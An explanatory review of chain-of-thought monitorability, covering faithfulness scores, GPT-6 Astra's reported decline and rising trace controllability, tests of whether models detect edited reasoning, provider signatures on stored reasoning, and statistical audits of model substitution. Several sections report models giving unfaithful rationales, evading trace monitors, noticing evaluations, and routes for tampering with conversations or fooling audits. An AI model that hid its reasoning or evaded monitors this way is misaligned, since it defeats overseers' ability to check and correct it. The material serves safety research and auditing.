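Among runs that include the hint and give the hinted answer, F is the share in which the monitor attributes the answer to the hint, and R is the smallest share in which the hint must have caused it. If 20% of runs give 13.5 ml without the hint and 80% do with it, the hint caused at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, so R is 60/80, or 75%. A monitor that attributes the answer to the hint in 60% of the hinted runs that give 13.5 ml scores 0.6/0.75, or 0.8.

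That figure is a best case, since it assumes that every flag fell on a run that the remark changed. If R is exactly 75%, up to 25 of the 60 points could come from flags on the other runs, in which case the monitor would have caught only 35/75, or 47%, of the runs that the remark changed. *Learning to Be Monitored* and an October 2026 note by Guan's group each derive upper and lower bounds for this problem.

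Longer traces generally score higher, probably because they give the monitor more to find, so comparisons between models have to account for length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the tests to a version of Google's Gemma that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. This model's traces were shorter than ordinary Gemma's but about as monitorable, so a new architecture doesn't have to reduce monitorability. However, the comparison included no outcome-property cases, because the model never misbehaved on the one public dataset.

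### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability has decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long document of test results. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor, and OpenAI varied what it could read:

| What the monitor read besides the input | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
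|---|---|
| The trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long traces of equal length. That comparison helps explain the decline but understates the gap a customer would see, because Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same medium effort setting. At that setting, Astra scored lower in almost every test.

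In two tests, Astra's traces remained less informative even when long. In one, which is close to the nurse's situation, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. Astra's answers shifted towards the opinion, but the trace gave what looked like an independent rationale. Its final answers, however, mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young's keyword search suggested the opposite pattern for open models, with the hint appearing more often in the trace than in the answer.

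Some of the other differences are weak evidence. OpenAI reviewed several by hand and attributed them to monitor errors or disagreements with the grader. One apparent advantage for Astra rested mostly on two missed cases. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result if it has at least three positive cases, and with three, the true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The overall decline is more convincing than any single result because OpenAI found it across many tests and could explain most of it by trace length.

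OpenAI also found that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks with reasoning switched off. It cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take a human, may have grown about tenfold. By the necessity argument, reading the trace no longer offers any assurance on these tasks.

### Whether models can control their traces

A model that can control its reasoning trace could keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it. Researchers call this ability controllability. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced CoT-Control, a test suite that pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. In that paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" only 5% of the time. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle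 to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low scores as reassuring.

Later models weakened this reassurance because they were better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compares traces of similar length. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning about a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing the instruction and then broke it, while Astra complied from the first word. All three models solved the problem correctly.

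A high control score doesn't always mean a less monitorable trace. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) compared twelve models and found that those better at adding text or changing its style tended to have more monitorable traces, while those better at leaving things out often had less monitorable ones. The second result is tentative because only two of the eight tasks involved leaving things out, but it is a good reason to report the abilities separately. These findings give little reassurance about Astra, because its control improved on all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested.

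It is unclear why controllability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra. Yueh-Han Chen, Robert McCarthy and colleagues built CoT-Control, and one of them noted in a reply under their forum summary that more reinforcement learning had reduced controllability in their experiments. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning traces, and quite confident that the architecture isn't responsible.

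Following an instruction in a test is also different from hiding something unprompted. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but the company found no sign that it could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI isn't justified in claiming that the model can't do this. The objection is fair, since failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding it.

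### Reports from November and December 2026

OpenAI has since looked for causes earlier in development. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability, controllability and the ability to reason without a trace. Models that were better at predicting text before any reasoning training were also better at reasoning without a trace, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

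OpenAI's card for the next version after GPT-6 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model is better at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend from UK AISI's tests of unreleased models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

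Reading the trace can make a monitor worse at catching violations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's card doesn't explain the result or give the number of records, but even with 50 records, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The written justifications may have swayed the monitor, or the two models may share blind spots because they come from the same family. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only the actions.

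Training might reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for their mutual information with the output, meaning how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. This stage improved monitorability in three test models whose traces had become less informative through earlier training. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one, but it still optimises the trace directly. It is not known whether the gains would hold in a large commercial model.

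### Summaries in place of traces

Customers can repeat few of these measurements because many products show them at most a summary of the trace. A hint test on such a product also tests the summarizer.

The nurse's model might write that it is choosing 13.5 ml because the pharmacist suggested it, while the summary reads "Calculated the dose from the child's weight". The test would then count the trace as unfaithful even though it disclosed the hint. Suppose one model acknowledges hints in 60% of its traces and its summarizer keeps 50% of those mentions, while a second acknowledges them in 40% and its summarizer keeps 90%. The measured rates would be 30% and 36%, so the model that acknowledges hints less often would score higher. A summary could also make the opposite error and present a passing mention as a reason. Tests that edit the trace don't work on a summary, because the model never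 used that text to reach its answer. Separating the model's omissions from the summarizer's errors requires the raw trace and the summary from the same run, and usually only the provider has both.

Publishing raw traces would solve this problem. Korbak and colleagues point out that users could then report what they find, but that a company might come under pressure to train its models to produce traces that look safe. They don't recommend for or against publishing.

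### How far self-reports can be trusted

A developer's own figures are most useful for comparing its models on the same tests. They don't support a ranking of companies, because companies may use different tasks, monitors and reasoning lengths. OpenAI's account of Astra is more credible than most such reports because it is unfavourable to the company, and UK AISI's results are consistent with it.

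Claims about training are much harder to check. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has pledged not to optimise its leading models' traces directly. However, OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded traces while training some models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. An outside review can test a company's argument, but it still depends on the data the company chose to collect and share.

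Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. According to Exame, a November OpenAI study found that six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real programming work, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%.

Independent evaluators have had only partial access to reasoning traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its traces on two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI also temporarily asked UK AISI to process raw traces only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

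## Edited reasoning traces: whether models notice and how providers protect them

Monitors, auditors and the model itself all work from the text of a trace, which someone may have changed before they read it. Recent experiments suggest that the model usually doesn't notice such changes, or at least doesn't mention them, even though it wrote the original.

### How prefilling works

Prefilling means writing the beginning of a model's reply, which the model then continues. If the supplied text sits between the markers that enclose reasoning, the model processes it as if it had generated it. In the nurse's case, a caller could send her question with a trace that already contains "18 × 15 = 280 mg", and the model would continue with the division.

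A model can't tell directly whether it wrote a given token, because it computes its internal states from the text so far, and apart from rounding, those states are the same whether the model chose the token or a caller typed it. The only clue to an edit is text that conflicts with the question or that the model would have been unlikely to write. If a caller changed "270" to "280", for example, the model would probably have given "270" the higher logit at that point.

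Researchers use prefilling in the faithfulness tests that edit traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) list other uses, such as giving a model a stronger model's reasoning or removing steps that might lead to unsafe answers. All of these uses could fail if the model noticed the edit and changed its behavior in response.

### Detecting an edit

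Napa and colleagues tested four open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The questions were the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, 200 from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 30 from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. The researchers made six kinds of edit and used different ones in different tests:

| Edit | In the nurse's case | Tests that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant sentence | A remark about the Amazon rainforest in the middle of the arithmetic | After reasoning, during reasoning, location |
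| Replace the trace with another model's | A different model's working for the same dose | After reasoning, during reasoning |
| Delete the second half | The trace stops at "270 mg" | After reasoning |
| Paraphrase all the supplied text | Every step reworded | During reasoning |
| Delete one step | The line "270 mg" is missing | Location |
| Paraphrase one step | "Eighteen times fifteen gives 270 mg" | Location |

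In the first two tests, a random half of the traces had been edited. In one test, the model saw a complete trace and had to judge whether anyone had modified it. In the other, the model received the first half of a trace and had to finish the reasoning, answer the question and then judge whether the half it was given had been modified.

Without a warning that someone might have changed the reasoning trace, models detected edits no better than chance. They didn't comment even when half the trace was missing or another model had written all of it. The main experiments therefore included the warning in the prompt. Accuracy was then usually a little above 50%, but often the difference wasn't statistically significant. Irrelevant sentences were the easiest edit to detect. Models did no better, and often worse, while they were still reasoning than when they judged a finished trace.

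The study could have missed a weak ability to notice edits, because each model judged each question only once. A score has to reach about 57% to differ significantly from chance with 200 questions, and about 68% with 30. But even a score of 57% would be poor protection. A model that missed 80% of the edited traces and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched ones would score 57.5%.

Napa and colleagues also repeated the finished-trace test on traces written by other models. If a model recognised its own style, edits to its own traces should stand out more. On MMLU-Pro, no model did significantly better on its own traces, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored higher on traces from other models. The researchers conclude that the models have only a general ability to spot odd reasoning. This is plausible, but a gap smaller than about 10 points would not have been significant. The prompts also differed,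 since one told the model that the trace came from another model.

### Locating an edit

In the location test, the researchers edited every trace, told the model what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the rate at which models found the irrelevant sentence ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B. They found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent of cases. In one of those cases, the trace discussed options A to G and then I, and Kimi K2.5 pointed out that H was missing.

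The 89.5% figure is weak evidence about careful tampering, because the inserted sentence was always the same one about the Amazon. In a variant of the test during reasoning, the researchers inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. Detection accuracy fell well below 50%, which is strange because a model that always answered "no" would score about 50%. The models may have flagged untouched traces more often than edited ones, or failed to give a verdict in the required format. Either way, they seem to have been detecting irrelevance rather than the edit itself.

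### Edits that affect a decision

Napa and colleagues cite only one earlier study of this question, informal work from 2025 in which Cywiński and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but they more often noticed edits that contradicted their instructions or affected their decisions.

In one experiment, researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to act as a harmful medical assistant and to call out any tampering with its thoughts. They then inserted a thought about putting patient safety first. The model flagged tampering in 38% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 2%. After the edit, 92% of its answers were still harmful, compared with 100% without it. The model was less reliable in another experiment, where an instruction to answer questions wrongly led it to report tampering in 20% of unedited traces.

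Someone who tampers with a trace usually wants to change a decision, so the 38% is more relevant than the results for random deletions. But the inserted thought openly contradicted the model's instructions, which an edit such as changing a child's weight would not do.

A model can also correct an edit without reporting it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the traces of open-weight models with seven kinds of edit. The models usually recovered, often by expressing doubt about what they had just read, though some edits more than tripled the length of the trace. Paraphrasing shortened the traces and lowered accuracy. Lanham's group found almost no loss of accuracy from paraphrasing in 2023, but they tested an older model whose traces averaged four sentences. Together with the location results, the more recent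 drop in accuracy suggests that rewording a trace can harm the reasoning even though models can hardly ever identify the reworded step.

### Consequences for testing and security

These results make faithfulness tests that edit traces somewhat more credible. Such tests normally don't warn the model about edits, and unwarned models didn't report even drastic ones, so models are less likely to have recognised the test and adjusted their answers. On-policy edits should be even harder to notice, because the model generated the replacement text itself. However, these experiments record only what models report, and a model could react to an edit without mentioning it.

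The same results mean that the model is no safeguard against tampering. If someone changed the weight in the nurse's stored trace from 18 kg to 28 kg, the model would probably continue the arithmetic and arrive at 17.5 ml. Its best chance of noticing the change would be to compare the trace with the question. Qwen3-235B did this in one test, when a substituted trace listed the answer options in a different order from the question. An attacker who could also edit the question could remove the mismatch.

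Napa and colleagues suspect that leading commercial models are better at this, but they couldn't test any because the providers don't accept prefilled reasoning. Anthropic, for instance, returns an error for any prefilled reply on Claude 4.6 and later models, and earlier models don't accept one while reasoning is switched on. These restrictions prevent outsiders from repeating the experiment, but they also block the simplest way to tamper with reasoning. The remaining way is to edit the stored conversation that a customer sends back with each new request.

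### How providers carry reasoning from one request to the next

An agent often has to stop in the middle of its reasoning. To look up the child's weight, for example, it sends the hospital's software a request, known as a function call, and resumes when the result arrives. In the meantime, the provider can store the unfinished reasoning or give the customer an encrypted copy to send back.

According to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI stores the reasoning by default and the customer refers to it by an identifier, so the customer has nothing to edit. Customers who don't allow OpenAI to keep their data can request an encrypted copy instead. When the customer sends it back, the server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. The guide, which dates from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models, presents the encryption as a privacy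 measure and describes no check that the rest of the conversation is unchanged. OpenAI's API reference also describes the encrypted copy as a way to continue a conversation without stored data.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted record for Gemini models, which works as a "save state" during function calls. Gemini 3 models return an error if a required signature is missing from the current turn, even at the lowest reasoning setting. Customers can omit the signature if a response contains no function call. Google also documents a value that skips validation for function calls its API did not generate, such as those in a history from another model. It calls this a last resort because it makes the model perform worse. A conversation that Gemini accepts could therefore include an invented look-up of the child's weight.

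### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's documentation describes the most extensive check of the three. In 2025, Anthropic described the signature on a reasoning block as a way to verify that Claude had generated it. Verifying the origin alone doesn't stop someone from moving a genuine block, for example by pasting one about a 28 kg child into the conversation about the 18 kg child.

Preserved thinking, the newer check, also requires the system prompt, tools and all earlier messages to match those that produced the block. Anthropic says this prevents anyone from replaying reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. It says users had been able to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block.

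The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, unless an older account opts in. Where it applies, the documented rules imply these results:

| Change to the nurse's stored conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the encrypted reasoning | The API rejects the request |
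| Someone types new reasoning into a block whose readable field is empty | The API ignores the new text and uses the encrypted copy |
| Someone changes 18 kg to 28 kg in her first message | The API returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option |
| Someone changes the weight and also removes every reasoning block | The request succeeds, and the model reasons afresh from the wrong weight |
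| Someone changes 11.25 ml to 112.5 ml in the latest answer | The request succeeds, because no reasoning block comes after the change |

The last two cases show that the check prevents reasoning from being reused in another conversation, but doesn't protect the conversation itself from edits. In the last case, the model's next reasoning block would be tied to a history that already contains 112.5 ml. The conversation would then pass the check with the altered answer, and fail if someone restored the correct one.

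Some mismatches produce no error. If a block is unreadable because it came from certain other Claude models or, on four of the newest models, from an unlinked account, the API drops it and continues. A successful request therefore doesn't prove that the model received its earlier reasoning.

A rejected signature doesn't prove tampering. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that on 23 January the API rejected signatures when customers moved conversations between Anthropic's own service and the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, even though those customers had done nothing wrong.

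### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature shows that the provider issued the reasoning, but not that the reasoning is faithful. The API would sign invented working for 13.5 ml just as it would sign a genuine calculation.

Claude's signature also doesn't verify the summary that the nurse can read. It covers the full reasoning, which she can't decrypt to compare with the summary. The provider doesn't control the figures that a model works from. If the hospital's software returns the wrong weight, the provider will preserve the reasoning based on it unchanged.

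People who run an open-weight model get no such check unless they build one. OpenAI tells developers who use its gpt-oss models to keep the plain-text reasoning in the conversation after a function call so that the model can continue. Anyone with access to the stored text can edit it. To detect edits, the operator would have to sign the text when the model generates it and verify the signature before each request, using a key that someone editing the text can't access.

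## Checking from outside that a provider ran the model it claims

A signature can prove which company issued a text, but not which model generated it. Suppose the hospital pays a hosting company for a large open-weight model, but the company runs a smaller one under the same name. The company could still sign the smaller model's replies, and the signatures would be valid.

### What a provider could change

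Running a large model is expensive, so a provider can save money by doing less computation than it charges for. Providers also change what they run for other commercial reasons or by mistake.

| Change | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Cheaper model | A model with 8 billion parameters answers requests for one with 70 billion |
| Heavier quantization | The server stores the right model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 |
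| Hidden prompt | The server adds an instruction to recommend a vitamin supplement |
| Different sampling | The server uses a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
| Rewritten text | The model answers 11.25 ml and the server changes it to 112.5 ml |

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that some substitutions have innocent causes, such as a provider sending requests to a less busy model. They also describe how a provider can evade an audit, either by substituting a cheaper model on only a random share of requests or by recognising likely test questions and sending them to the genuine model.

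Many audits involve running a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models. With a closed model, they can compare a service's outputs with its earlier outputs or with those of another service, such as the developer's own.

### Simple checks that miss a substitution

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models often named their family correctly, but their answers about their size or quantization were reliable less than 5% of the time. A hidden prompt telling other models that they were Llama also made most of them answer that they were Llama.

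In earlier work, classifiers that recognise a model's writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used them to tell four models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy was close to 50%, the same as guessing. Benchmarks were little better, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Few auditors could run the benchmark enough times to confirm such a small gap.

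Comparing texts directly has the opposite problem of flagging honest providers. With greedy decoding on 100 prompts, the outputs of various services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies of the models. Numerical noise explains some of the mismatch, and differences in the providers' software probably explain some too.

### Comparing two samples of text

A statistical test avoids this problem by asking whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from the provider and from a trusted copy, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

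MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, z and z′ are replies from the provider, and k measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are. The most effective version of k counts the positions at which both replies have the same token.

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two replies from the provider, but a reply from the copy matches a reply from the provider at only 54%. The MMD is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.12. To judge whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

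Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the share of experiments in which it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. In a harder version comparing characters instead of tokens, it always detected a completely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

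Cai and colleagues had less success. On smaller models, the test detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time, usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the median of 77.4% also covers easier cases such as 4-bit quantization and watermarks. Cai and colleagues also used the shuffling method, which Gao and colleagues say can reduce power.

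Random substitution weakened the test further. Even on larger models, where the test did better, its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version. But a provider that substitutes a fifth of its replies saves money only on those, so an audit that misses this may still deter cheating on a larger scale.

### One reply per prompt

A provider might notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the provider only once. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes the audit harder to recognise. The auditor repeats prompts only on the trusted copy, typically generating 100 replies to each.

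The auditor scores every reply by how unlikely its tokens are under the trusted copy. For each token, the auditor looks up its rank among the copy's possible next tokens, where the most likely token has rank 1. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. If the provider's reply to the nurse's question scores higher than 83 of the 100 trusted replies, its percentile is 0.83.

An honest provider's percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. A model that picks unlikely tokens too often will have too many percentiles near 1. With n percentiles in ascending order, r₁ to rₙ, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

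ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The percentiles 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a test statistic of 0.02, while 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.51. The second set is just uneven enough to reject the provider's claim at the 5% level. A real audit would use many more prompts.

For the same number of requests to the provider, this test had more power than the MMD test in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tried, including quantization, hidden prompts and random substitution. It still could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. It also reduces each reply to one number, so it would miss a change that didn't affect the distribution of those numbers, such as replacing "left" with an equally likely "right".

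### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected answers to ten requests for a random choice, in four languages, from 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Collecting all the answers cost less than $35.

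He compared the answer distributions p and q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

D is the KL divergence with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the result is 0.31.

To verify a model, an auditor averages this divergence over several requests and accepts the provider's claim if the average is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the auditor accepts more impostors but rejects fewer genuine models. When the threshold was set to make these two error rates equal, both were 7.3% using all 40 combinations of request and language, and 10.6% using eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers.

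These error rates are low for such a cheap test but too high to justify accusing a provider. If five of 100 providers served the wrong model, a test with a 7.3% error rate would on average catch nearly all five but also flag about seven honest ones. The test makes more sense as a first screen, with a more expensive test for the providers it flags.

The figures are also optimistic because the genuine cases compared two halves of the same set of answers, whereas a real audit compares a provider's answers with a reference collected elsewhere. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC (the chance that a genuine match looks closer than an impostor) fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Every impostor was a different model from the one claimed, so the error rates don't show how well the test would detect a quantized copy of the claimed model. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose hidden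 reasoning can't be turned off.

For agents, the check can compare choices of tool instead of choices of word. *AgentProv* (2026) sends requests that several tools could handle, records which tool the model picks, and adds up the squared differences between the observed frequencies and a reference model's. If the reference model looks up the dose in a database 80% of the time and uses a calculator 20% of the time, while the provider's model uses the database 60% of the time and the calculator 40%, the sum for that request is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

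### Replaying a finished output

The tests described so far compare distributions, so they can't check a particular reply. Replay checks a single reply by feeding it through a trusted copy of the model. Because the copy already has the whole text, it can process all the tokens in parallel, which in practice is three to five times as fast as generating them one by one.

The provider can make replay more informative by sending a compact record of the model's internal states, called a fingerprint. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the state at the last layer once every 32 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, each state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the method keeps only the 128 largest because rounding affects large values less than small ones.

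Storing the position and value of each number would take 768 bytes, so the method encodes them in a polynomial. For example, if it kept only two numbers, a 7 at position 3 and an 11 at position 5, both points would lie on the line y = 2x + 1, and the provider could send only the coefficients 2 and 1. The verifier would recompute the state, find the largest values at positions 3 and 5, and check that the line gives values close to the ones it computed. The real method uses 128 coefficients and whole-number arithmetic, and its fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

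The verifier allows for rounding by comparing the values approximately. One part of the check counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, which is roughly their order of magnitude. The fingerprint fails if there are more than 38 mismatches:

| What the provider ran | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on different GPUs or with different attention kernels | At most 28 |
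| The right model with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy in detecting changes of model, prompt and number format. They chose the thresholds using some of the same measurements, so this isn't an independent test, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that reusing the measurements probably doesn't matter for models and prompts. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small, and they expect very small changes to a prompt or the parameters to be harder to detect.

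*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter fingerprint called Activation-DiFR. The provider and verifier use a shared random matrix to compress each state into a few numbers, then measure the distance between their results. Compressing with a random matrix approximately preserves distances, so states that were far apart usually stay far apart. Activation-DiFR required 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

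### Why a fingerprint does not prove who wrote the text

A matching fingerprint shows that the genuine model produces the recorded internal states when it reads the text, but not that the model generated the text. A provider could feed any text through the genuine model, including text that a person typed, and record states that match. If someone changed the nurse's answer to 112.5 ml before computing the fingerprint, the verifier would still find a match, even if the model would not have written "112.5" itself.

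Fingerprints still remove only part of the financial motive for cheating. Karvonen and colleagues argue that they remove it because a provider that uses a cheaper model has to run the genuine one as well. But reading a finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, so a provider could let a small model write the reply, run the large model over it once and still save money. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this.

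### Sharing the random seed

To check that the text came from the model, the verifier has to repeat the sampling. In the second method from *DiFR*, called Token-DiFR, the provider and verifier use the same random seed, so they get the same random numbers. Many inference engines sample a token by adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with its softmax probability.

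The score for a token measures how far it falls short of the verifier's choice:

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here v is the verifier's token, c is the one the provider claims, ℓ is the logit, g is the random number and T is the temperature. With three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
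|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The verifier picks the second token. If the provider claims the first, the score of 0.1 could easily come from rounding. A score of 1.5 for the third token is much harder to explain by rounding. Without the seed, none of the three would look suspicious, since even the third has a probability of about 10%.

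This makes Token-DiFR harder to evade than a check on probabilities alone. The verifier assigns slightly lower probabilities on average to a 4-bit model's tokens, but a provider can hide this by slightly lowering the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, a test of average probability did barely better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

They report that over 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider and verifier share a seed, but their detailed results vary by model. The rate was about 99% for two models with 8 billion parameters, but ranged from 95% to nearly 100% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depending on the hardware and software. A 4-bit version of that model matched 93% of the time, so counting matches would be a poor test. The size of the scores is more informative, especially when the verifier averages them over many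 tokens.

The table shows how well the average score separated faulty set-ups from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest runs used several hardware configurations. The strict columns include only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. In every column, 0.5 means the score did no better than chance.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit model: AUC | 4-bit model: strict AUC | 8-bit KV cache: AUC | 8-bit KV cache: strict AUC |
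|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The claim that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization is therefore fair, although an auditor who wants very few false alarms should check closer to 1,000. Activation-DiFR needed only two to four tokens for the same task. Token-DiFR was much worse at detecting a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1. Even with 10,000 tokens, its AUC was only 0.769 unless the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

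The results also depend on which set-ups count as honest. A standard program from Hugging Face ran the correct Qwen3-30B-A3B model with larger deviations than Karvonen and colleagues would treat as noise, so they left it out of the main comparison. Among tokens that passed the sampling filters, its average score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Someone has to decide in advance how much deviation to accept, and a stricter limit will catch more cheating but also flag more unusual software.

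Token-DiFR is better at finding a persistent change than a single edit. Even with the right model on matching hardware, about four tokens in 10,000 from Llama 3.1 8B fell outside the verifier's sampling filters. A high score at "112.5" would be a good reason to examine the nurse's record, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had changed it. Even her whole answer is too short to check reliably for quantization, so the auditor would have to combine it with many others.

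To use the method, an auditor needs the model's parameters, a seed the customer can set, and the details of the provider's sampling program. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to share, so an auditor can already use the method on any open model whose provider allows greedy decoding. However, a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique where a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

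### What audits of real services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine providers. Each service offered one of four Llama models. The output distributions of 11 services differed from those of the parameters Meta released. Each audit cost less than $1. If all 31 services had used the released parameters, chance alone would have flagged only one or two at the 5% threshold from the simulations, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some services' outputs were further from those of the released parameters than a different model's outputs would have been.

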